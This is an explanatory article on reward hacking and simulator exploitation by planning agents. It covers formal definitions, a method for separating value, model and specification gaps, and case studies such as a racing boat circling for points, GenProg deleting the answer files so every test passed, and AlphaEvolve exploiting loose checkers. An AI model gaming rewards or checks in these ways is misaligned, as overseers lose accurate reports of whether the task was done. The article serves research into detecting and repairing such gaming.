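# Reward hacking when agents plan in learned rather than exact simulators

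## Planning agents, simulators and the errors each can contain

A planning agent is a computer program that tries out actions in a simulator before it takes them. The simulator predicts each action's outcome, a numerical reward scores that outcome, and the agent takes the action whose outcome scores highest. Programs that play Go and chess work this way, and so do many robot controllers. Most of the theory behind planning agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn from rewards by trial and error.

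An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan finds good plans, but it also finds plans that score well by mistake, and a stronger search tends to find more of these mistakes. Some are in the reward, because the person who wrote it left something out. Others are in the simulator, which may predict events that would never happen. A program that plans with the actual rules of chess always predicts correctly where a move will leave the pieces, but a simulator learned from data nearly always contains errors.

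### A robot with two routes

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a crate from a shelf to the loading dock. The route through a narrow aisle takes 6 moves, and the route around the outside takes 12. A quarter of the time, a forklift blocks the aisle, and the robot can't see it until it is 3 moves in. The robot then has to back out and take the outside route, for a total of 18 moves.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here, that means which square the robot is on, whether it holds the crate and whether it has met the forklift. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring square. The *transitions* are the rules, which may involve chance, that determine the next state after the robot acts. The engineer also sets a *reward* for each step, such as −1 for every move and +20 for delivering the crate.

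A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Running a policy in a simulator produces a *rollout*, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the sum of those rewards. Going round the outside has a return of 20 − 12 = 8. Trying the aisle has a return of 14 when it is clear and 2 when it is not, or 11 on average, so the robot should try the aisle. If the forklift were there more than half the time, the robot should go round the outside instead.

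Most systems also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours the quicker route even if moves carry no penalty.

The *value function* gives the expected return from each state onwards. Three moves into the aisle, the value is 17 if the way ahead is clear and 5 if the forklift is there. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives 14, and subtracting 1 for each of the three moves made to get there gives 11 again. In general, the value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected (discounted) value of the next state. A computer can calculate every value exactly for a small warehouse. Go has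 far too many positions for that, so a Go program relies on a neural network's estimate of the value, which can be wrong.

### Looking ahead and training in advance

In decision-time planning, the robot uses its simulator when it has to choose an action, looking ahead from its current state and picking the action that begins the best predicted future. In background planning, it uses the simulator beforehand. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher returns over many simulated deliveries, and the finished policy then acts without looking ahead. Murphy points out that lookahead adapts easily to a change of reward, since the same simulator works for any goal, but that it is much slower to act. Many systems combine the two kinds of planning. Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft, is close to a pure case of background planning. Its developers trained a simulator on 2,500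 hours of recorded human play, trained the policy to imitate the players, and then improved the policy entirely inside the simulator.

Tree search is the usual form of lookahead when the agent has a limited set of distinct moves. Even with four moves to choose from, there are almost 17 million sequences of 12 moves, so the search has to be selective. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one state at a time. Each pass starts at the current state and works down the tree, choosing the action with the highest sum of its average return so far and a bonus for actions that have seldom been tried. A common bonus is *c*√(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*,*a*)), where *N*(*s*) counts visits to the state, *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and *c* controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds the state, estimates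 the return from there, and updates the averages along the path it took. After the allotted number of passes, the agent plays the move that did best in the search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, reduces the amount of searching with a neural network that has two outputs. The policy output directs the search towards promising moves, and the value output estimates the result of the game from a given position, so the search can stop early.

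When actions are continuous, like the force on a wheel, a planner can't list them as separate branches. Trajectory optimization instead treats the whole sequence of actions as one list of numbers and adjusts it to raise the predicted return as far as it can. Random shooting, the crudest method, draws many lists at random, runs each through the simulator and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method draws lists from a bell curve, refits the curve to the few that scored highest, and draws again. Other methods compute how the return would change with each number and adjust the numbers to increase it. A robot normally carries out only the first action on the best list, checks where it has ended up and plans again, which is called model predictive control. A list fixed in advance can't be adapted to what happens along the way, and Murphy gives a small example of how this lowers the return. One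 opening action guarantees 20. The other leads with equal probability to one of two places, where the right turn earns 30 and the wrong turn earns nothing, and the right turn is different in each place. A fixed list makes the right turn half the time and averages 15, so the optimizer chooses the 20, even though an agent that could see where it was before turning would earn 30 every time.

### Exact, hand-written and learned simulators

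All of these planners take the simulator's predictions as given. How far they can do so safely depends on where the simulator came from.

An *exact simulator* has the same transitions as the environment in which people will judge the agent. The rules of Go are an exact simulator for a program that will play Go. A *physics engine* is a simulator that programmers write by hand from the laws of mechanics. It is exact for an agent that will be judged inside the engine, but only approximate for one that will be judged in the physical world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, describes how agents playing hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo learned to "surf" on boxes, because the set-up let them push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. Seekers did reach the hiders this way in MuJoCo,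 but if a team had meant to put the same policy into a physical robot, the simulator's prediction that surfing works would have been false.

A *learned simulator*, also called a world model, is usually a neural network that its developers train on recorded experience to predict the next state from the current state and an action. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans with one. Such a network is most reliable in situations like those in the recordings, but nothing confines a planner to those situations. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes how the policy then reaches states unlike any in the data, where the predictions no longer match the real environment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) attributes a further problem to mismatched objectives, since the network is trained to predict accurately, while the agent needs it to predict whatever matters for the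 task. Murphy gives the example of a network of limited size that learns from images. It may predict the background correctly, because the background fills most of the picture, but neglect a small moving object that the task depends on.

In the warehouse example, the agent's reward, simulator and value function can each fail in a different way. Suppose the engineer gives the +20 reward every time a crate crosses the dock line. The robot can then step back and forth over the line with the same crate, gaining 18 for every two moves, and even a perfect simulator would not prevent this. Or suppose the reward is right, but the simulator is a network trained on logs from careful human drivers. No driver in those logs steered into a rack, so the network had no data showing that racks are solid. It may predict that the robot can pass through one and reach the dock in 4 moves, for a return of 16,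 which is higher than any real route gives. Finally, the reward and transitions may both be right while the value function is wrong. A learned value function might assign 19 to a square right beside the dock even though a locked gate stands between them, and a search that stops at that square will send the robot to the gate.

| Simulator | Reward | Transitions | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
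| Exact | Can be wrong | Right by definition | Can be wrong if learned |
| Physics engine, for a real robot | Can be wrong | Wrong where the hand-written physics departs from the real thing | Can be wrong; if learned from the engine's rollouts, it also absorbs their errors |
| Learned | Can be wrong, and in a new way if the network predicts the reward too | Wrong where data were thin or the network missed what mattered | Can be wrong; if learned from the network's rollouts, it also absorbs their errors |

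An exact simulator therefore does not guarantee sound play. Murphy notes that people have beaten supposedly superhuman Go programs with adversarial strategies, which steer a program into positions it handles badly. Those programs had the right rules and a reward based only on who won, so the fault probably lay in the network's learned judgement.

### Reward hacking and model exploitation

*Reward hacking* means scoring high on the reward as written while failing at what its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for the same thing, defining it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In the standard example, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, with the game's score as the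 reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would track progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

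*Model exploitation* means choosing behaviour that scores high in the simulator only because the simulator is wrong. In the best-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained a network to imitate a scenario from the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent had to survive as long as possible while monsters threw fireballs at it. In early experiments it learned to move in ways that made the fireballs fizzle out as they formed, which the real game does not allow. When the researchers turned the randomness of the network's predictions down very low, the monsters stopped shooting whatever the agent did. Policies trained in that version mostly scored a perfect 2,100 there but did worse in the real game than random button-pressing, which averages 210. The agent caused the fizzling fireballs but not this second failure, though the simulated score was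 misleading in both cases.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), a paper on robot learning, treats it as the typical outcome of planning in a learned simulator. But Ha and Schmidhuber also trained an agent successfully in a harder version of their learned simulator, where fireballs could move less predictably than in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of their work, reports that this agent survived for 1,092 time steps on average in the actual game, which beat both the 750 that counts as solving the task and the agent's own score in the simulator. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans by trajectory optimization in a learned simulator, reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, and attributes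 this to a short planning horizon and constant replanning. This is one fairly simple task, but it shows that a high score from a learned simulator can be accurate.

Not everyone separates model exploitation from reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming because they consider choosing the training environment part of specifying the task. Dharna and colleagues also classify the Doom agent's behavior as reward hacking, though they distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments within that category and acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives mathematical support for the broad usage by proving that any instance of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, though not the reverse. The narrow usage is more helpful for fixing a broken agent because, as Dharna and colleagues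 observe, flawed rewards and flawed environments usually need different repairs.

The boat and the Doom agent show why one check is not enough to tell whether a high simulated score is real and, if it is not, what to change. Rerunning the boat in CoastRunners would only have confirmed its score, since every point was genuine, so someone had to notice that it never finished the race. For the Doom agent, a few rounds of the real game were enough to expose the failure. More accurate predictions would not have helped the boat, because it trained in the game itself. The Doom agent's reward already measured the right thing, so the reward did not need to change. Telling such cases apart requires measuring the gaps between the score the planner predicted, the score in the simulator, the score in the real environment, and how much of the intended task the agent completed.

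## Find out which error the agent exploited

Suppose a planner estimates that its plan is worth 120, and the results are disappointing. An engineer can trace the error by putting four numbers on that one plan:

1. the planner's estimate, which is the return it predicted when it chose the plan
2. the return of a full rollout in the simulator, from the same starting state to the end of the task
3. the return in the real environment, on the same reward
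4. the score in the real environment on the intended goal, on the same scale as the reward

The *value gap* is the planner's estimate minus the simulated return. It arises mainly because planners rarely look ahead to the end of a task and rely on a value function for the rest. The *model gap* is the simulated return minus the real return, and the *specification gap* is the real return minus the score on the intended goal. Together the three gaps make up the whole overestimate. Here are two invented agents that both promise 120 and deliver 30:

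| | Learned simulator | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's estimate | 120 | 120 |
| Return in the simulator | 100 | 100 |
| Real return, same reward | 40 | 100 |
| Real score on the intended goal | 30 | 30 |
| Value gap | 20 | 20 |
| Model gap | 60 | 0 |
| Specification gap | 10 | 70 |
| Whole overestimate | 90 | 90 |

With the learned simulator, 60 of the 90 missing points are lost when the agent carries out the plan in the real environment, so the engineer should work on the simulator or on how hard the planner searches it. The agent using the exact simulator does earn all the predicted points, but for the wrong thing, so the reward most needs repair.

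A gap between estimated and actual value is harmful when it changes which plan the agent picks. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) examines TD-MPC2, a planner that combines a learned simulator with a learned value function. The paper compares the value function's estimates with the average return over 100 episodes and finds that the estimates are persistently too high. TD-MPC2 still performs strongly on some tasks, but it fails on many that involve walking humanoids.

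### Taking the measurements

All four numbers should use the same starting states and, if outcomes involve chance, be averaged over many runs. If the agent replans after every move, it should do so in both the simulated rollout and the real run. Otherwise the model gap will also include the benefit of replanning.

A value function estimates rewards far into the future, but a real episode ends, so discounting also needs care. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, therefore used only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards that would have come after the episode then carry less than 5 percent of the weight.

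The score on the intended goal is usually the hardest number to get, since an engineer who could compute it easily would have used it as the reward. It may have to come from people who watch the runs, or from a recount. Suppose the warehouse robot with the faulty dock-line reward delivers a crate in 12 moves, then steps back and forth over the line ten times in another 20 moves. Its return is 11 × 20 − 32 = 188. Rewarding the delivery only once gives 20 − 32 = −12, so the specification gap is 200.

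The gaps can also hide one another. A value function that is 60 too low would cancel a model gap of 60, and the planner's estimate would look accurate. The small specification gap in the learned-simulator example doesn't show that the reward is sound, because the plan may have failed in the real environment before it reached a loophole in the reward. The engineer should therefore measure all the gaps again after repairing the simulator.

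### When a gap is evidence of exploitation

A model gap of 60 shows that the simulator was wrong about this plan, but not that the planner favoured the plan because of the error, since the simulator might overestimate every plan by 60. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) describes the opposite bias, in which a simulator underestimates every policy by the same amount and still ranks them all correctly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a video model's predicted success rates for eight versions of a robot policy were too low but ranked the versions accurately.

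Younger measured a gap of this kind in experiments comparing several planners that steered a simulated robot past hazards using a learned simulator. Some planners drew many random action sequences, and others used gradients, which might be expected to lead them to the simulator's errors. With the shortest planning horizon, each planner's predicted return exceeded its actual return by between 2.05 and 2.19, a large gap on a task where most planners earned around 1 per episode. The overestimate was nearly the same for all of them, and Younger attributes it to the way the value function was trained, which deliberately favours the better outcomes in the data. The study found no evidence that the main gradient-based planner exploited the simulator more than random sampling did. But every planner in the comparison was optimizing, so the study can't rule out that they all exploited it to a similar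 degree.

The better test is whether the gap grows with more optimization, starting from a policy that nobody optimized in the simulator. Suppose a policy that copies human drivers returns 75 in the simulator and 70 in reality. A light search finds a plan that returns 85 in the simulator and 65 in reality, and a full search finds one that returns 100 and 40. The model gap has grown from 5 to 20 to 60 while the real return has fallen, which is strong evidence of exploitation. If the copied policy had instead returned 90 in the simulator and 30 in reality, the gap would already have been 60 before any search, and the full search would not have widened it. The same test works for the value gap and the specification gap.

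*PrimeSim* (2026) compares predicted and actual success rates for eight fixed robot policies. The policies' actual success rates ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 percent in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks that stands in for the real environment here. PrimeSim's predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and never by more than 7, and it ranked all eight policies correctly. A second learned simulator was off by 8.3 points on average, and its errors grew with the policies' skill. But it underestimated the three best policies, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, whereas exploitation would lead to overestimates. The sign of a growing gap therefore matters as well as its size.

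Accurate predictions for fixed policies are also weak evidence that a simulator will be accurate for a planner that searches for new behaviour. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* points out that the more candidates a planner compares, the more likely one is to benefit from an unusually favourable error. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an artifact. Another survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), recommends testing learned simulators under heavy optimization to see whether a policy can benefit from impossible contacts or other false predictions.

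Once the numbers suggest that the simulator is at fault, someone should watch the rollout and judge how realistic it is, in order to find the false prediction. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives an example in which one simulated route through a maze takes 7 steps and another takes 3 by clipping through a wall. A person asked which route is better at the task may choose the shorter one, but the same person would probably reject it if asked which is more realistic.

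### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Theorists define hacking and exploitation by comparing how two measures rank policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition for rewards. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and *J*₂(π) its expected return under another, in the same environment. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

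*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

When the written reward differs from the true reward, an agent that switches to a policy with a higher written reward can earn less true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. A written reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete but unhackable. Because it ignores the kitchen, it may score two plans equally when one is better, but it never ranks the worse plan higher.

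*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, extends this definition to simulators. It keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition models, such as the real environment's and a learned simulator's. The models are *exploitable* on a set of policies if, for some policies π and π′ in the set, π has a higher return than π′ under one model and a lower return under the other. The paper calls any such reversal a *value inversion*, whether it comes from the rewards or the transitions.

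The warehouse robot's learned simulator makes an error when it scores the impossible route through a rack at 16, above the route through the aisle at 11.

A simulator can be wrong without causing any inversion. Two models are *equivalent* on a set of policies if they rank those policies the same way, and a model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return. According to the theory, pairs of models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are almost always exploitable.

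### Why inversions are so hard to avoid

A policy that assigns probabilities to actions can change by small amounts, for example by making the robot slightly more likely to enter the aisle. The *gradient* of the return is the direction of policy change that increases the return fastest. At any given policy, the real and simulated returns each have their own gradient.

If the gradients of the real and simulated returns point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Suppose a policy has two parameters, its real gradient is (1, 0), and its simulated gradient is (1, 1). A small step in the direction (1, −2) changes the real return at a rate of 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 1 and the simulated return at a rate of 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1. A policy slightly forward in that direction is therefore better in reality but worse in the simulator than one slightly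 back, so the two policies form a value inversion.

The only way to avoid this is for the gradients to point in the same direction at every policy in the region where neither is zero. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the two models must then rank all policies the same way, even outside the region. The proof relies on the return being a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, which means its values in a small region determine its values everywhere.

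This leads to the main theorem, which is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent on it are exploitable. A set of policies is *open* if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best. Considering only good policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

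The argument compares returns regardless of why they differ, so it also covers two reward functions in one environment. Skalse and colleagues had already proved that case by another method. Both papers assume a finite number of states and actions, so neither proof directly covers a robot with continuous movements.

### How rewards and simulators differ

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking. When the simulator wrongly ranks policy π′ above policy π, the proof counts how often each policy takes each action in each state of the true environment, giving later visits less weight. It then defines a new reward for each state and action as the count for π′ minus the count for π. This reward is higher for whatever π′ does more often, so it ranks π′ above π in the true environment, whereas the original reward ranks π above π′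 there. The two rewards are therefore hackable. But the construction requires knowing which policies the simulator misranked, so it doesn't provide a way to repair the simulator by editing the reward.

The reverse fails in a simple case. Suppose the true reward is given for pressing a red button and the written reward for pressing a green one, whatever state the agent is in. The two rewards are hackable, because always pressing red is best under the true reward and always pressing green is best under the written one. But changing the transitions can't reverse either ranking, because neither return depends on which states the agent visits.

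Returns also respond differently to changes in the reward and in the transitions. If the policy and environment stay fixed, a reward halfway between two others gives a return halfway between theirs. This doesn't hold for transitions, because their probabilities multiply over successive steps. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it gets through two doors, each of which opens with probability *p*. Its expected return is *p*², which is 0 at *p* = 0 and 1 at *p* = 1, but 0.25 rather than 0.5 at *p* = 0.5. Transition probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1, while a reward can be any number. The earlier proofs about rewards depend on the simpler geometry of rewards, so they don't carry over to simulators.

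Skalse and colleagues proved a result that does not carry over to learned simulators. For any reward function and any finite set of policies that behave differently enough, there is another reward function that is unhackable with respect to the original and neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually change the original reward towards its opposite. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that treats some policies as equal where the original ranked them, without reversing any ranking.

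*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original statement. A set of only two policies never meets this condition. If the two tie, there are no other policies to rank, so the reward is trivial.

The paper shows, using an example with two states and two actions, that no similar guarantee exists for simulators. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one of the states. Whatever the transitions are, the first policy gets the highest return, the second gets 0, and the third falls in between, so every simulator ranks them correctly. The guarantee would require two simulators that are unexploitable but not equivalent, and no such pair exists here. The paper leaves open whether there is a simple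 condition under which such pairs exist.

### How large inversions are, and whether planners find them

The theorem proves that inversions exist, but they may be tiny, so the paper also defines ε-exploitability. This requires one policy's return to be more than ε above another's in one model and more than ε below it in the other. A further theorem gives a planning horizon short enough to rule out inversions above a chosen size. The paper measures inversions in a three-state example where no return can exceed 10. It compares a reference model with other models on policies that take the first action with the same probability in every state. One model's worst transition error was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its largest inversion was 0.66. Another had a smaller worst error, 0.64, but an inversion of 4.35. The worst prediction error is thus a poor guide to how badly a simulator will misrank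 policies.

Researchers have also found inversions in robot simulators. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), one of the video models tested predicted a higher success rate for the weaker of two versions of a policy. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies on real robots and in 3D reconstructions of the same scenes. In eight of nine comparisons, the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality. In the ninth, the policies succeeded 40 and 35 percent of the time in reality, but 37.5 and 73.75 percent of the time in simulation. Choosing the policy that did better in simulation would have lowered the real success rate by only 5 percentage points, and a difference that small could be due to chance unless there were many trials.

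*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a measure called the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each misranking of two policies by the difference in their real performance. It takes the largest such difference for each policy and averages these over all the policies. If the two policies from the ninth comparison were the only ones, the result would be 0.05.

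A planner may also never reach the policies that a simulator or reward misranks. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition of hackability includes behaviour with a low written reward and a high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

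Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimization reduces the true reward. They generated many small environments with pairs of true and written rewards, and optimized the written reward with increasing strength. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This figure depends on the mix of environments they chose and covers only faulty rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often planners exploit learned simulators. But it shows that strongly optimizing a faulty measure doesn't always cause this kind of harm.

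### Comparing the agent with a baseline

Some later definitions depend on whether optimization left the designer worse off. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. It calls the written reward a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In the earlier example with an exact simulator, the agent scored 30 on the intended goal. Under this definition, it hacked the reward if the base policy scores 45 on that goal, but not if the base policy scores 20, even though the specification gap is 70 in both cases.

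One of their experiments controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. But the cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. The true reward also fell below the base policy's level in the four other environments they tested. They selected these settings to study reward hacking, so the results don't show how common it is.

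The correlation also gives a lower bound on how much the true reward must have improved. Measure the improvement in each reward over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*,

where χ² measures how far the optimized policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. Suppose *r* = 0.8 and χ² = 4. The square root is then 1.2, so a proxy improvement of 1.6 guarantees a true improvement of at least (1.6 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.5. A proxy improvement of 1 would guarantee nothing. The bound holds only if the optimized policy avoids any state and action that the base policy never visits.

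*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes a similar comparison within Skalse and colleagues' framework, though it calls their definition particularly strict. It proves that a repaired reward is unhackable on a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward.

Many possible true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy, so Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst of them. They report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method achieves. But the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be in states the base policy never visits. None of these baseline definitions deals with errors in a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests extending the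 correlation approach to transition models, but leaves this for future work.

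## Check the reward and the rules of an exact simulator

An exact simulator has no model gap, but a high score can still be misleading. The reward may leave out part of the goal, or the program that implements the rules may allow moves its author never intended. Both faults appear as a specification gap, while a wrong value function appears as a value gap.

An engineer should check an exact simulator in this order:

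1. the reward
2. the code that implements the rules
3. the rounding and tolerances in that code
4. the value function, if the planner uses one

The value function comes last because the planner learns it from the rewards and the rules. A repair to either means training it again.

### A reward that leaves out part of the goal

OpenAI reports that its racing boat scored more by circling in a lagoon than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way. Circling was therefore the better policy under that reward, and a stronger planner would only have found it sooner.

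In a 2020 DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which an agent receives along the way to make the final goal easier to learn. They warn that a shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*. A potential-based reward assigns a number Φ to every state and gives the agent γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Discounting these rewards by γ and adding them up over a rollout of *T* steps cancels the intermediate terms, leaving γ^*T*Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀). The total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so going round in circles earns nothing extra.

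This would fix the reward for the warehouse robot that stepped back and forth over the dock line for a return of 188. Let Φ be 20 when the crate is on the dock side and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Carrying the crate over the line still earns 20, but carrying it back now loses 20. The same behaviour now returns −12, as if the robot had been rewarded for the delivery only once. The equivalent for the boat would be to reward distance along the course and subtract the same amount for going backwards.

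The quickest way to find this kind of fault is to list where the points came from. For the boat, that list would show the same three targets over and over.

A new reward needs the same check as the old one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how high it lifted the block that started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures now showed a nearly tenfold improvement, but when Krcah watched them, he saw them toppling head first and swinging their feet into the air.

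### Rules as coded and rules as intended

A bug can give an agent reward even when the reward is sensible. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, their algorithm made 798 copies of a neural network, altered each copy at random, played a game with each one, and averaged the 50 best, judged only by game score, to get the network for the next round.

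In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms. One agent completed the first level and then jumped about in what looked like a random pattern. The platforms began to blink, the game stayed on the first level, and the agent gained close to a million points before time ran out. The researchers could not explain why the game did this.

The trick often failed. Each test run began with a random pause of up to 30 steps, and in 22 of 30 runs the same network scored low. The best of three training runs averaged 263,242 points over its tests, about the average of eight scores near a million and 22 low ones. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Someone who saw only the average might have attributed it to good play, and someone who reran the agent once would probably have missed the bug. It is safer to look at the individual scores, replay the moment when one jumps, and check whether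 the game's written rules allow what happened.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a Q*bert agent that apparently didn't rely on a bug. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to regain it, so the agent kept repeating the move. The game's programmer could fix the blinking platforms, but to stop the jumping, an engineer would have to change the reward, perhaps by deducting points for every lost life.

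Seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game learned to surf on boxes because of a rule whose effect nobody foresaw. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained hiders and seekers against each other. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area so that seekers could not use them to climb in. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves along even in mid-air, so a seeker gripping the box beneath it moved the box too.

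The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building. Training against an opponent can therefore counter a loophole without anyone editing the code, though it worked only partly here. The hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Surfing may not have needed a fix, since the seekers did find the hiders and the researchers were studying how competition leads agents to use tools.

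### Rounding, tolerances and automatic checkers

Some exploits depend on how a computer stores numbers. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project in which Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected the problem to be difficult, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The software braked with such enormous force that the number for the force was sometimes too large for the computer to store. The number then rolled over to zero, and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle. For a real aircraft, this would be a model gap, since the simulator predicted a landing that could not happen. But a programmer could find and correct the faulty calculation, which is rarely true of an error in a neural network.

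When the task is to write a program or find a mathematical object, an automatic checker can replace the simulator. The checker runs the candidate, so there is no doubt about what it does. But the checker may still test for something other than what people want. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, once changed a sorting program to return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with the correct answers in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, and the tests then gave every program a perfect score.

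In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs, a checker scores what each program produces, and the best programs are the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the checker tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. A function that must never be negative, for example, can pass such a test and still dip below zero between the points.

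The same danger arises in the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the checker computed the largest shape that could follow it. A checker that tested only separate positions along the path might keep parts of the shape that cut through a wall between those positions. The mathematicians therefore used very small steps and counted only the parts that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version, this guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate for the same shape was 1.84. The guaranteed volume was still larger than their estimates for the two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

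Another problem is whether a convex polygon can exist in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. If a checker accepts distances that are nearly equal, AlphaEvolve can exploit this by pushing corners almost together or very far apart. The mathematicians scaled every polygon to the same overall size and divided its error by the square of its shortest side, so making that side ten times shorter multiplies the penalty for the same error by 100. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every corner had four.

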